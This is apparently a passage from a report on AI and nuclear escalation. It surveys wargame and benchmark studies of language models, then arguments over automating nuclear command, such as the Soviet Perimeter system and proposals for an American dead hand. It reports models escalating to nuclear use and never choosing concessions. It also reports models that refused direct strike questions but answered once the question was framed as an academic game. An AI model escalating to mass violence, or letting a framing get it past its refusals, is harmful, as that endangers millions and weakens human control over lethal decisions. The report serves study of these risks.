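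All five models escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in one or two of every 1,000 actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

Two studies from 2026 tested more capable models. Nearly every game in one study reached the level of nuclear use, while the models in the other almost never recommended it.

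### One turn of a nuclear game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a tournament run at King's College London between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21. The players led two nuclear powers, Alpha with more warheads and Beta with a larger army. Every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only a description in words.

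Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how this worked. According to the prompt, GPT-5.2's rival was trying to overthrow its government, and "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national annihilation. The side with more territory at the turn 20 deadline would win, and GPT-5.2 was behind. It could also see each side's military strength and a record of what Gemini had announced and then done over the last five turns.

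Each model first wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the other's next move. GPT-5.2 predicted that Gemini would expand its nuclear attacks. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2, which had often threatened more than it carried out, would stay with conventional weapons.

Each model then announced a move and chose one, and the two did not have to match. GPT-5.2 announced and chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", worth 725, which it described as several small strikes "strictly limited to military targets". But under the rules, any nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that would raise it by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident would know. An accident raised GPT-5.2's move three steps to 1,000, the attack on the capital and cities.

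Finally, the program compared the two sides' values and shifted territory to the side with the higher value, in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear combat also destroyed part of both armies. The rules deducted nothing for civilian deaths, and Gemini lost the game.

GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times through an accident. Payne sees some real restraint in its choice to stop short of all-out war, but that choice gives limited protection. If the chance of an accident is 10% a turn, a player that chooses the step just below all-out war for five turns has a 41% chance of ending up there anyway.

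### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. For each model, the table counts twelve games against rivals and both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Reached 450, a limited nuclear strike | Reached 850, a threat to destroy cities | Reached 1,000, all-out nuclear war |
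|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

AI Frontiers describes the models as having reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions but is a share of games. The models made about 650 moves, and only 28 moves worth 450 or more came before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be about one move in nine. The 95% may also slightly overstate the share of games with nuclear use, because threats worth 850 and 950 rank above an actual strike, so a game could pass 450 without anybody firing a nuclear weapon.

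Deadlines appeared to affect GPT-5.2 the most. It reached 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. But the deadline games also had more alarming stories, including a coming first strike and the overthrow of the government, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He notes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike story when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself played a part. That would be worrying for nuclear command, where a president may have only minutes to decide.

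The first-strike story is also the closest the tournament came to Petrov's situation. Players were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Two models responded as differently as two officers might. In one game, Claude wrote that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another, Gemini accepted the warning and chose all-out war on turn four.

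Eight of the thirty options were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model chose was a return to the starting positions, in about 7% of cases. Kennedy, by contrast, helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

### The same model in a different test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice on single decisions instead of having them play a game. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country was deciding and how the prompt described the danger, then ran each version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers.

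In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat and rejected a first strike as disproportionate. Across all the scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear attacks in less than 2%.

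GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the test. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but reached the level of nuclear use in nine of its fourteen games in Payne's.

Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision had a 1% chance of nuclear use, about 28% of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.99^32). That is far below 95%, so the rules, the stories and the opponent's moves must explain much of the remaining difference. But a low rate per answer is not very reassuring if staff on both sides would consult a model dozens of times in a crisis.

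The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

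### Human players as a baseline

Neither of the 2026 studies included human players, so they cannot show whether the models were more or less cautious than people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with older models in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave the same game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. In the game, small Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near Taiwan, and then an American AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills some of the Chinese crews.

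GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. Among teams that began with de-escalatory choices, 65% of the human teams took aggressive action in the second round, compared with 73% of the GPT-4 teams and 86% of the GPT-4o teams. The difference between the human and GPT-4 teams is within the margin of error.

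The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. If newer models have the same weakness, a military could not get a cautious adviser just by telling a model to be cautious. The game had no nuclear options, so it does not allow a comparison of how the experts and the models would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

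The record of people in nuclear wargames is mixed. Rivera and colleagues cite research suggesting that human players tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. They also cite a history of wargaming by the scholar John Emery, who found that heavily computerised games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. This may be because the computers did not account for the moral and human consequences. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied declassified American games from the Cold War, found senior players reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Proud Prophet, a large American game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people, according to the strategist Paul Bracken.

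Even a good human baseline would not show what leaders would do. Players face no real consequences for ordering a nuclear strike, and they may take risks out of curiosity or because they know the game is about to end. A real leader could lose their family and country, and Payne suggests that fear of this helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. If fear mainly makes people careful, leaders are more cautious than players, and comparisons with players understate the difference between leaders and models. But fear can also make a leader strike first, and games cannot show which effect would be stronger.

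### Whether the tests invite escalation

Payne's rules reward escalation because the higher move gains territory and a concession loses it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* goes further.

That 2026 paper describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins immediately with no risk of retaliation. Several of the nine models tested refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues note that some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

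The benchmark has no winner, but its format also favours force because it offers four forceful options and only one peaceful one. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Adding two sentences to the prompts, one about a threat to the nation's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike, made no significant difference to how often five of the eight models recommended nuclear use. DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations increased from 16% to 24%, and two other models showed smaller increases.

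In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's reveal little about real escalation. In his own, more detailed simulations, nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it usually stayed limited. He reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had given the model material that included lessons from wargames, so its output may partly have repeated what people had already concluded.

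Critics can fairly object that the tests encourage escalation, and the escalation rates are not forecasts. But real crises can encourage escalation too. A government may believe that it will lose allies if it backs down, or that it must act before a deadline. A model that is cautious only when nothing rewards escalation would be least dependable in such crises, where caution matters most.

Newer models have already replaced those in both 2026 studies, so the exact percentages will become outdated, though some patterns may last longer. Payne found that his models' styles resembled those of earlier versions in a tournament of simpler games, and Gemini was again the most ruthless. Even so, a military would have to test the version it planned to use.

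### Advice without authority

AI Frontiers objects that these studies test a use of AI that no government is considering. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers also argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to follow a machine's advice on the most important decision of their lives. No state has announced a plan to let a chatbot launch nuclear weapons, and the studies are not evidence that any state will.

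The argument is strong for presidents but weaker for the people who brief them. Long before a president decides, staff officers summarise intelligence, judge what the enemy intends and draw up options. A confident president can reject every option and still be misled about what is happening. The chatbot that caused the false report about the Chinese ship had no authority over anyone, yet its mistake nearly led to a boarding. Rivera and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on such advice could leave the model making the decisions in practice.

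Because the models' answers vary from run to run, an officer who asks once might receive a nuclear threat as the recommended option, while a colleague who asks the same question receives a conventional one. Neither would know how much the answer depended on chance. Staff could ask several times and pass on the full range of answers, though this would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

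Nobody yet knows how much such advice would change a decision. A military system would have its own instructions, secret documents and tools, and might behave quite differently from the public models in these tests. Its users might ignore reckless advice, or trust it because earlier advice had been good. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the models' tendencies alter the decisions people make with them. Researchers could test this by giving teams of officers the same simulated crisis, some with a model and some without, and secretly varying how aggressive the model's advice is.

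## Which readings of the record support removing human steps

The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. It is tempting to conclude that armed forces should take people out of such decisions and let one machine pass its result straight to the next. But human error at some step is only part of the case for removing people from it. The full argument needs four premises:

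1. People at this step have caused danger or made it worse.
2. A machine would make fewer serious mistakes there.
3. The machine's mistakes would not coincide with those of the remaining checks.
4. Removing the person would not add pressure elsewhere in the chain.

Sending the launch order meets all four conditions fairly well. People who relay messages under attack make mistakes, machines relay them more reliably, and a fault in a transmitter is unrelated to a false reading from a satellite. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American system from 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the order even if an attack destroyed the command centers.

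Aiming the missiles is a less clear case. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped targeting each other in peacetime, but software could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds. That speed probably made leaders more comfortable with the change. However, Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan. An accidental launch would head for the United States, so automating this step made it more important to prevent accidents at an earlier step.

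Automated systems can also reproduce the mistakes of the people who supply their data. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to tell Soviet leaders when they had to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched the leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. VRYAN therefore provided little independent check on the leaders' judgment.

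### Locks and triggers

An automated lock can only block a weapon's use, while an automated trigger can start or advance it without a new human decision. Both take discretion away from people, but a failed lock may prevent the president from using a weapon, whereas a failed trigger may set off a weapon that nobody wants to use.

The best-known lock in the nuclear arsenal is the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon itself. In 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry with a rifle to prevent unauthorised use. President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962. The early ones were combination locks with a few digits. Later ones sit inside the warhead, interrupt the circuit that arms it, and disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

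With these locks, the pilots and soldiers who held the weapons could no longer decide on their own to use them, because they needed a code from higher up. The locks did not give any machine the power to fire. Parts of the military resisted them because a jammed lock or a missing code could stop a legitimate launch. American missile submarines went without them for decades.

A lock also does not restrain anyone who has the code, and it accepts a properly coded order whether or not the order is wise. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian military establishments held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed that they had to get them from their presidents. He later claimed that the Air Force had once set the code for its silo missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied.

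A lock can turn into a trigger if its default changes from not firing to firing. Suppose a system fires after thirty minutes unless an officer objects. The officer can veto this only while the telephone line works. If an attack or a power cut disables the line, the system fires without anybody's approval. Asking what a device does when nobody responds helps show whether it is a lock or a trigger.

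### What each reading supports

On the safeguards reading, removing a person makes sense only if that person was not a separate check. An example is a second officer who reads the same screen as the first and always agrees.

The deterrence reading is more open to removing human steps, because the threat of retaliation can work whether a person or a machine carries it out. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond automatically to an attack. He argued that the more automatic the response, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions" (quoted in the online magazine War on the Rocks). The box deters only if the enemy knows about it and believes it will work, and software is hard to show to an enemy. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to the game of Chicken. A driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window has lost control of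 the car without frightening the other driver. Waltz's version of deterrence also leaves little need for the box, since it holds that a small chance of devastating retaliation is enough.

If human judgment prevented nuclear war, people should keep deciding what a warning means and whether to fire. A state could still automate the steps in between, which involve no judgment.

The strongest support for removing human steps comes from the view that machines and procedures contained human error, but almost all the evidence for that view concerns devices that prevent use. The switch at Goldsboro stopped a bomb from exploding, and permissive action links stopped soldiers from arming weapons on their own. Extending these cases to automated triggers requires assuming that devices that are good at preventing use would also be good at starting it at the right moment. No state has ever retaliated with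 nuclear weapons, so the record contains no test of that assumption.

If nuclear survival was mainly luck, the record supports neither keeping human steps nor removing them. It weakens the objection to changing a system that works, because the old system may never have worked very well, but it gives no reason to trust the new one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz reasons that if luck was mainly responsible, adding AI is inherently risky unless the software is as reliable and explainable as a calculator, but that the risks may seem more manageable if planning and training were responsible.

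| Reading | What it supports | Extra premise needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Adding machines as separate checks, and removing people who only repeat another check | The machine fails independently of the remaining layers |
| Deterrence | Automatic retaliation after an attack | Retaliation is otherwise in real doubt, and the rival knows and believes in the machine |
| Human judgment | Automating the sending of orders, but not the assessment of warnings or the decision to fire | The machine would notice what the best officers noticed |
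| Human error contained by machines and procedures | Locks on weapons, crews and messages | Devices that are good at preventing use are also good at starting it |
| Luck | Neither keeping people nor removing them | Evidence about the new system that does not come from the years without nuclear war |

None of the five readings by itself supports a trigger that acts on a warning. The deterrence reading comes closest to supporting one that acts after an attack, and the Soviet Union apparently built such a system.

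### The Soviet dead hand

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described Perimeter to an American interviewer in December 1992 and called it the Dead Hand (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would set it off, and that it would then fire rockets that sent launch codes to all the remaining missiles, with "no need for anyone to push a button".

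In Blair's account, which draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, a small team at a radio station had to carry out some mechanical procedures, and everything else was automatic. The signals went directly to the missiles, so the crews in the field could neither help launch them nor refuse to. Horowitz and colleagues, using several accounts by former officers, describe a larger human role. Once the sensors detected a nuclear explosion, the General Staff would have between fifteen minutes and an hour to order a halt. After that, duty officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch the rockets.

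The accounts agree that people had to switch Perimeter on, and that they would do so only in a crisis. Korobushin made this point when his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off. Once the system was on, either one human decision remained or none did, depending on whether the people in the bunker could really refuse. Some former officials said the Soviet Union never put the system into service, though they may have meant only a fully automatic version.

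Blair describes a test on November 13, 1984, in which an order from a radio station near Moscow launched a communications rocket from southern Russia. The rocket signalled to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off for a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test is good evidence that the radio link worked, but it doesn't show who or what would have given the order in a war, because the General Staff had started the exercise.

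Moscow kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, so it could do little to deter them. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. When a doubtful warning comes in, a leader who expects an attack to destroy the arsenal must either use it or risk losing it. If retaliation will follow even after the leader is dead, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real. On this account, a trigger late in the launch process gave leaders time to judge the warning themselves.

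Perimeter offers the best argument for any nuclear trigger. It required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are much harder to misread than a warning on a screen. But the claim that it calmed Soviet leaders rests on officers' recollections, and nobody has identified a crisis in which a leader waited because of it.

Korobushin's interview also contains evidence against the claim. He said the main aim had been to launch as soon as an American attack was detected. By his account, radar would confirm an attack about fourteen minutes before the first impact. Leaders could take ten minutes to decide, the order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, leaving just under three minutes to spare. Other specialists believe Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike before retaliating. But if Korobushin is right, the Soviet Union spent billions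 of roubles on being able to fire quickly, which suggests that its leaders did not trust Perimeter enough to wait.

Perimeter would also have been most dangerous when it was switched on. If a single nuclear weapon had exploded by accident during a crisis and cut communications with Moscow, the system might have launched the entire remaining Soviet nuclear arsenal.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

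Lowther and McGiffin (August 2019), two American specialists in nuclear command, suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president with at most six minutes to decide. Under their proposal, the president would choose the responses to various attacks in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and give the order.

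Lowther and McGiffin listed three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles by road and rail. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could put its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little warning and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern was not which option the country chose. They also acknowledged that AI had many failures and that it had no past nuclear wars to learn from.

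Their American system would have gone well beyond Perimeter. As they pointed out, it would have chosen the response from its own assessment of the attack. It would also have acted earlier, on warning data, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions and for silence from the General Staff. It would therefore have had to avoid the kind of false warning that NORAD's display showed in 1979 and 1980.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the threat. He wrote that a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so leaders would have more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit a port but not the headquarters of the nuclear forces, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from a submarine near Washington were a real danger but had been one for decades. He preferred mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and in-flight refuelling for the president's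 aircraft, to keep somebody alive to give the order after an attack on Washington.

O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the information available in a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go, but a Go board always shows where the pieces are, while in a war the enemy would be feeding the sensors false data and destroying them. O'Brien was not against automation in general. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. Software that made the connection earlier would have been very useful without having any power to fire weapons.

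A CSIS commentary accepted that the two might be right about the shortage of time but rejected their solution. General Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, answered at a conference, "No. We do not." He described himself as one of the strongest supporters of military AI but said nuclear command was the area that gave him pause (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019).

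Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man. He complained that sceptics expect AI to be perfect before it replaces people, who make mistakes through stress, groupthink and bias. He added that the limits of AI in 2019 might not last, and AI has improved greatly since then. He also wrote that the country had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security, and that AI would need the same layers. This last point counts against his proposal more than for it, because if layers kept the country safe, that is a reason to add AI to them but not to remove the people who form one.

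The two renewed their call in 2024, but American policy has gone the other way.

### Authority given in advance

Predelegation let American commanders order nuclear retaliation without the president's decision, so a human still made the choice. They could do so if they had lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, much the same conditions that would have set off Perimeter. Blair called predelegation the American version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and "more distribution of launching authority". He dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, presumed in 1993 that they were still in force, and wanted the president to revoke them.

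Instructions written years ahead can contain serious mistakes. Declassified documents show that until President Johnson had the instructions changed in 1968, the American plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of them was responsible. If the Soviet Union had attacked alone, a machine following the old instructions would still have struck China. A human commander could at least have noticed that China had done nothing, though nobody knows whether the commander would have disobeyed.

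The drawback is that more people can make the fatal mistake. If ten commanders each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misjudging a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. The same false report could also mislead several of them at once.

Britain has a slower version, which O'Brien mentions as an alternative for the United States. Each prime minister writes a letter of last resort, which stays in a safe aboard every missile submarine. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Because the submarine is hard to find, the commander can take days to confirm this, so authority given in advance need not be used quickly.

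New threats to leaders could make predelegation more attractive. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that the United States might spread launch authority more widely if it feared that highly capable AI would make it easy to assassinate the president with drones. Other states might build dead hands. This is speculation, but the same fear of losing leaders led to Perimeter and the American arrangements.

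### What a human veto is worth

Suppose that 1% of the alarms that reach a person are real, and that the person stops half of the false ones but also wrongly blocks a fifth of the real ones. Out of 10,000 alarms, 100 are real and 9,900 are false, so the person prevents 4,950 false launches and blocks 20 justified ones. Removing the person and launching on every alarm would add about 250 false launches for each justified launch it restored (4,950 ÷ 20).

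In general, if *r* is the share of alarms that are real, *s* the share of false alarms the person stops and *b* the share of real ones the person blocks, then

false launches added per retaliation restored = (1 − *r*)*s* / *rb*

| Real alarms (*r*) | False alarms stopped (*s*) | Real alarms blocked (*b*) | False launches per retaliation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 20% | about 250 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 20% | about 25,000 |
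| 10% | 50% | 20% | about 23 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | about 25 |
| 1% | 5% | 50% | about 10 |

The share of alarms that are real matters most, and for nuclear attack it is probably far below 1%. Even at 1%, a poor reviewer who stops only one false alarm in twenty and blocks half of the real ones prevents about ten false launches for each retaliation lost. The table also helps explain why Perimeter was less reckless than a system that fires on warning, because an alarm is much more likely to be real once nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet soil and the General Staff has gone silent.

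These ratios treat the two errors as equally bad. With the original figures, removing the person reduces total harm only if a missed retaliation is more than 250 times as bad as a false launch. That weighting is hard to defend, because a false launch starts a nuclear war, while a retaliation comes after one has begun and kills millions without saving those already dead.

A believer in deterrence could fairly answer that the value of retaliation lies in preventing the attack, and the calculation can include this benefit. Suppose one false alarm reaches the president every ten years, and the president would stop half of them. Removing the president's veto would then add about a 5% chance of a false launch each year. To make up for this, more certain retaliation would have to reduce the annual risk of a deliberate attack by five percentage points, which is five times Hellman's estimate of the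 whole annual risk of nuclear war. If such an alarm came only once in a thousand years, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough, and the argument for removing the veto would be much harder to dismiss.

States also weigh the errors differently. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more that their sensors would miss a disarming attack.

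A fair comparison should also assume that the machine can tell some false alarms from real ones. A program that stopped 90% of false alarms and blocked only 5% of real ones would allow 990 false launches and block five retaliations across the same 10,000 alarms, fewer of each than the person. But if it had the same flaw as the software that raised the alarms, it might stop only 5% of the false ones and allow 9,405 false launches.

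Even if the better program is independent, replacing the person may be a mistake. Requiring both to approve a launch cuts false launches from 990 to 495 and raises lost retaliations from five to 24, so the person still prevents 26 false launches for each additional retaliation lost. This assumes that the person judges the alarm separately from the program.

### A ship under missile attack

The result can be the opposite for a warship. A sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. It arrives in less than a minute and a half if it flies at just under the speed of sound, and a supersonic one can arrive in half a minute. Many ships carry the Phalanx gun, which can find, track and shoot at such missiles by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode. The *Stark* had one in 1987, but it was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship.

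Suppose half of the alarms on a ship at war are real, and the person in charge stops 30% of the false ones but is too slow for 80% of the real ones. If the ship's gun never misses, removing that person would mean 15 more false shots and 40 fewer missiles hitting the ship for every 100 alarms.

A false shot usually only wastes ammunition, but it can kill. The attack on the *Stark* killed 37 people, and the *Vincennes* killed 290 when it shot down an airliner. With those figures, automatic fire leads to fewer deaths unless more than a third of false shots bring down an airliner. In peacetime near a busy airport, perhaps one alarm in 1,000 is real. Automatic fire would then lead to more deaths if as few as one in about 2,900 false shots hit an airliner, so the human step should stay.

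Navies also have two advantages that nuclear commanders lack. They can fire thousands of practice targets at a ship's defences and measure how often the machine is wrong. The gun's range also limits the damage from a mistake. In 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx fired at decoys launched by the battleship *Missouri*. A few rounds hit the battleship but killed nobody. A longer-range missile in automatic mode could do much more harm, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

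People still have to decide when to switch on automatic mode, and that takes good judgment about who else is nearby. Perimeter similarly replaced a later human decision about each launch with a single one at activation. This arrangement suits a ship, where the crew can see its surroundings and switch the gun off again minutes later. It suits a nuclear arsenal less well, because people would activate the system during a crisis and might not get to make another decision.

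### Which states will automate

Blocking a launch only delays retaliation if a state's submarines survive an attack, but a state that could lose its whole arsenal may never get another chance to launch. This is a good reason to believe Horowitz's claim that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with automation. He cites the American military's lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted to automate.

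The evidence is thin, as Horowitz acknowledges, and some cases fit poorly. Russia has many submarines and mobile missiles but has still developed an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces. That may be right, but it makes his claim harder to test. The United States gave launch authority to commanders in the 1950s, when it had far more nuclear weapons than any other country. A state may trust its missiles to survive and still fear that nobody will be left to order their use, so confidence in the command system probably matters as much as confidence in the weapons.

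Horowitz also expects dictators to be tempted by automation, because they distrust their own soldiers and it reduces the number who could refuse an order. AI Frontiers argues instead that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to hand over important decisions. Both could be right, since a dictator may insist on making the launch decision personally and still want machines to replace everyone who would carry it out. That arrangement would be consistent with the promise to keep a human in control of nuclear launch, but it would remove the officers who could object.

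AI could also weaken confidence by helping rivals track submarines and mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon, because finding submarines would take huge numbers of sensors with better batteries, and a mobile launcher can drive away before a weapon arrives. If he is wrong, the states that lose confidence would have the strongest reason to build triggers. He points out that they would also have the least reason to sign an agreement against them.

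### American law and policy

American policy opposes an automated nuclear trigger but is less specific about automation in the rest of the command-and-control chain. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits to keeping a human "in the loop", but a president can replace that policy without asking Congress. In March 2025 General Cotton told senators that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", as Shanahan records. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise lists meaningful human control first among five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons.

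Congress also stated, in section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defence authorisation act, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. That would rule out an American version of Perimeter. But turning a key is a positive action even if the person turning it cannot check the warning. The provision also does not restrict predelegation.

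For other weapons, the main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and before use. The directive exempts supervised systems from these approvals if they defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if the systems fire only at objects such as missiles, not at people. A ship's gun in automatic mode, with a sailor watching who can switch it off, falls under this exemption.
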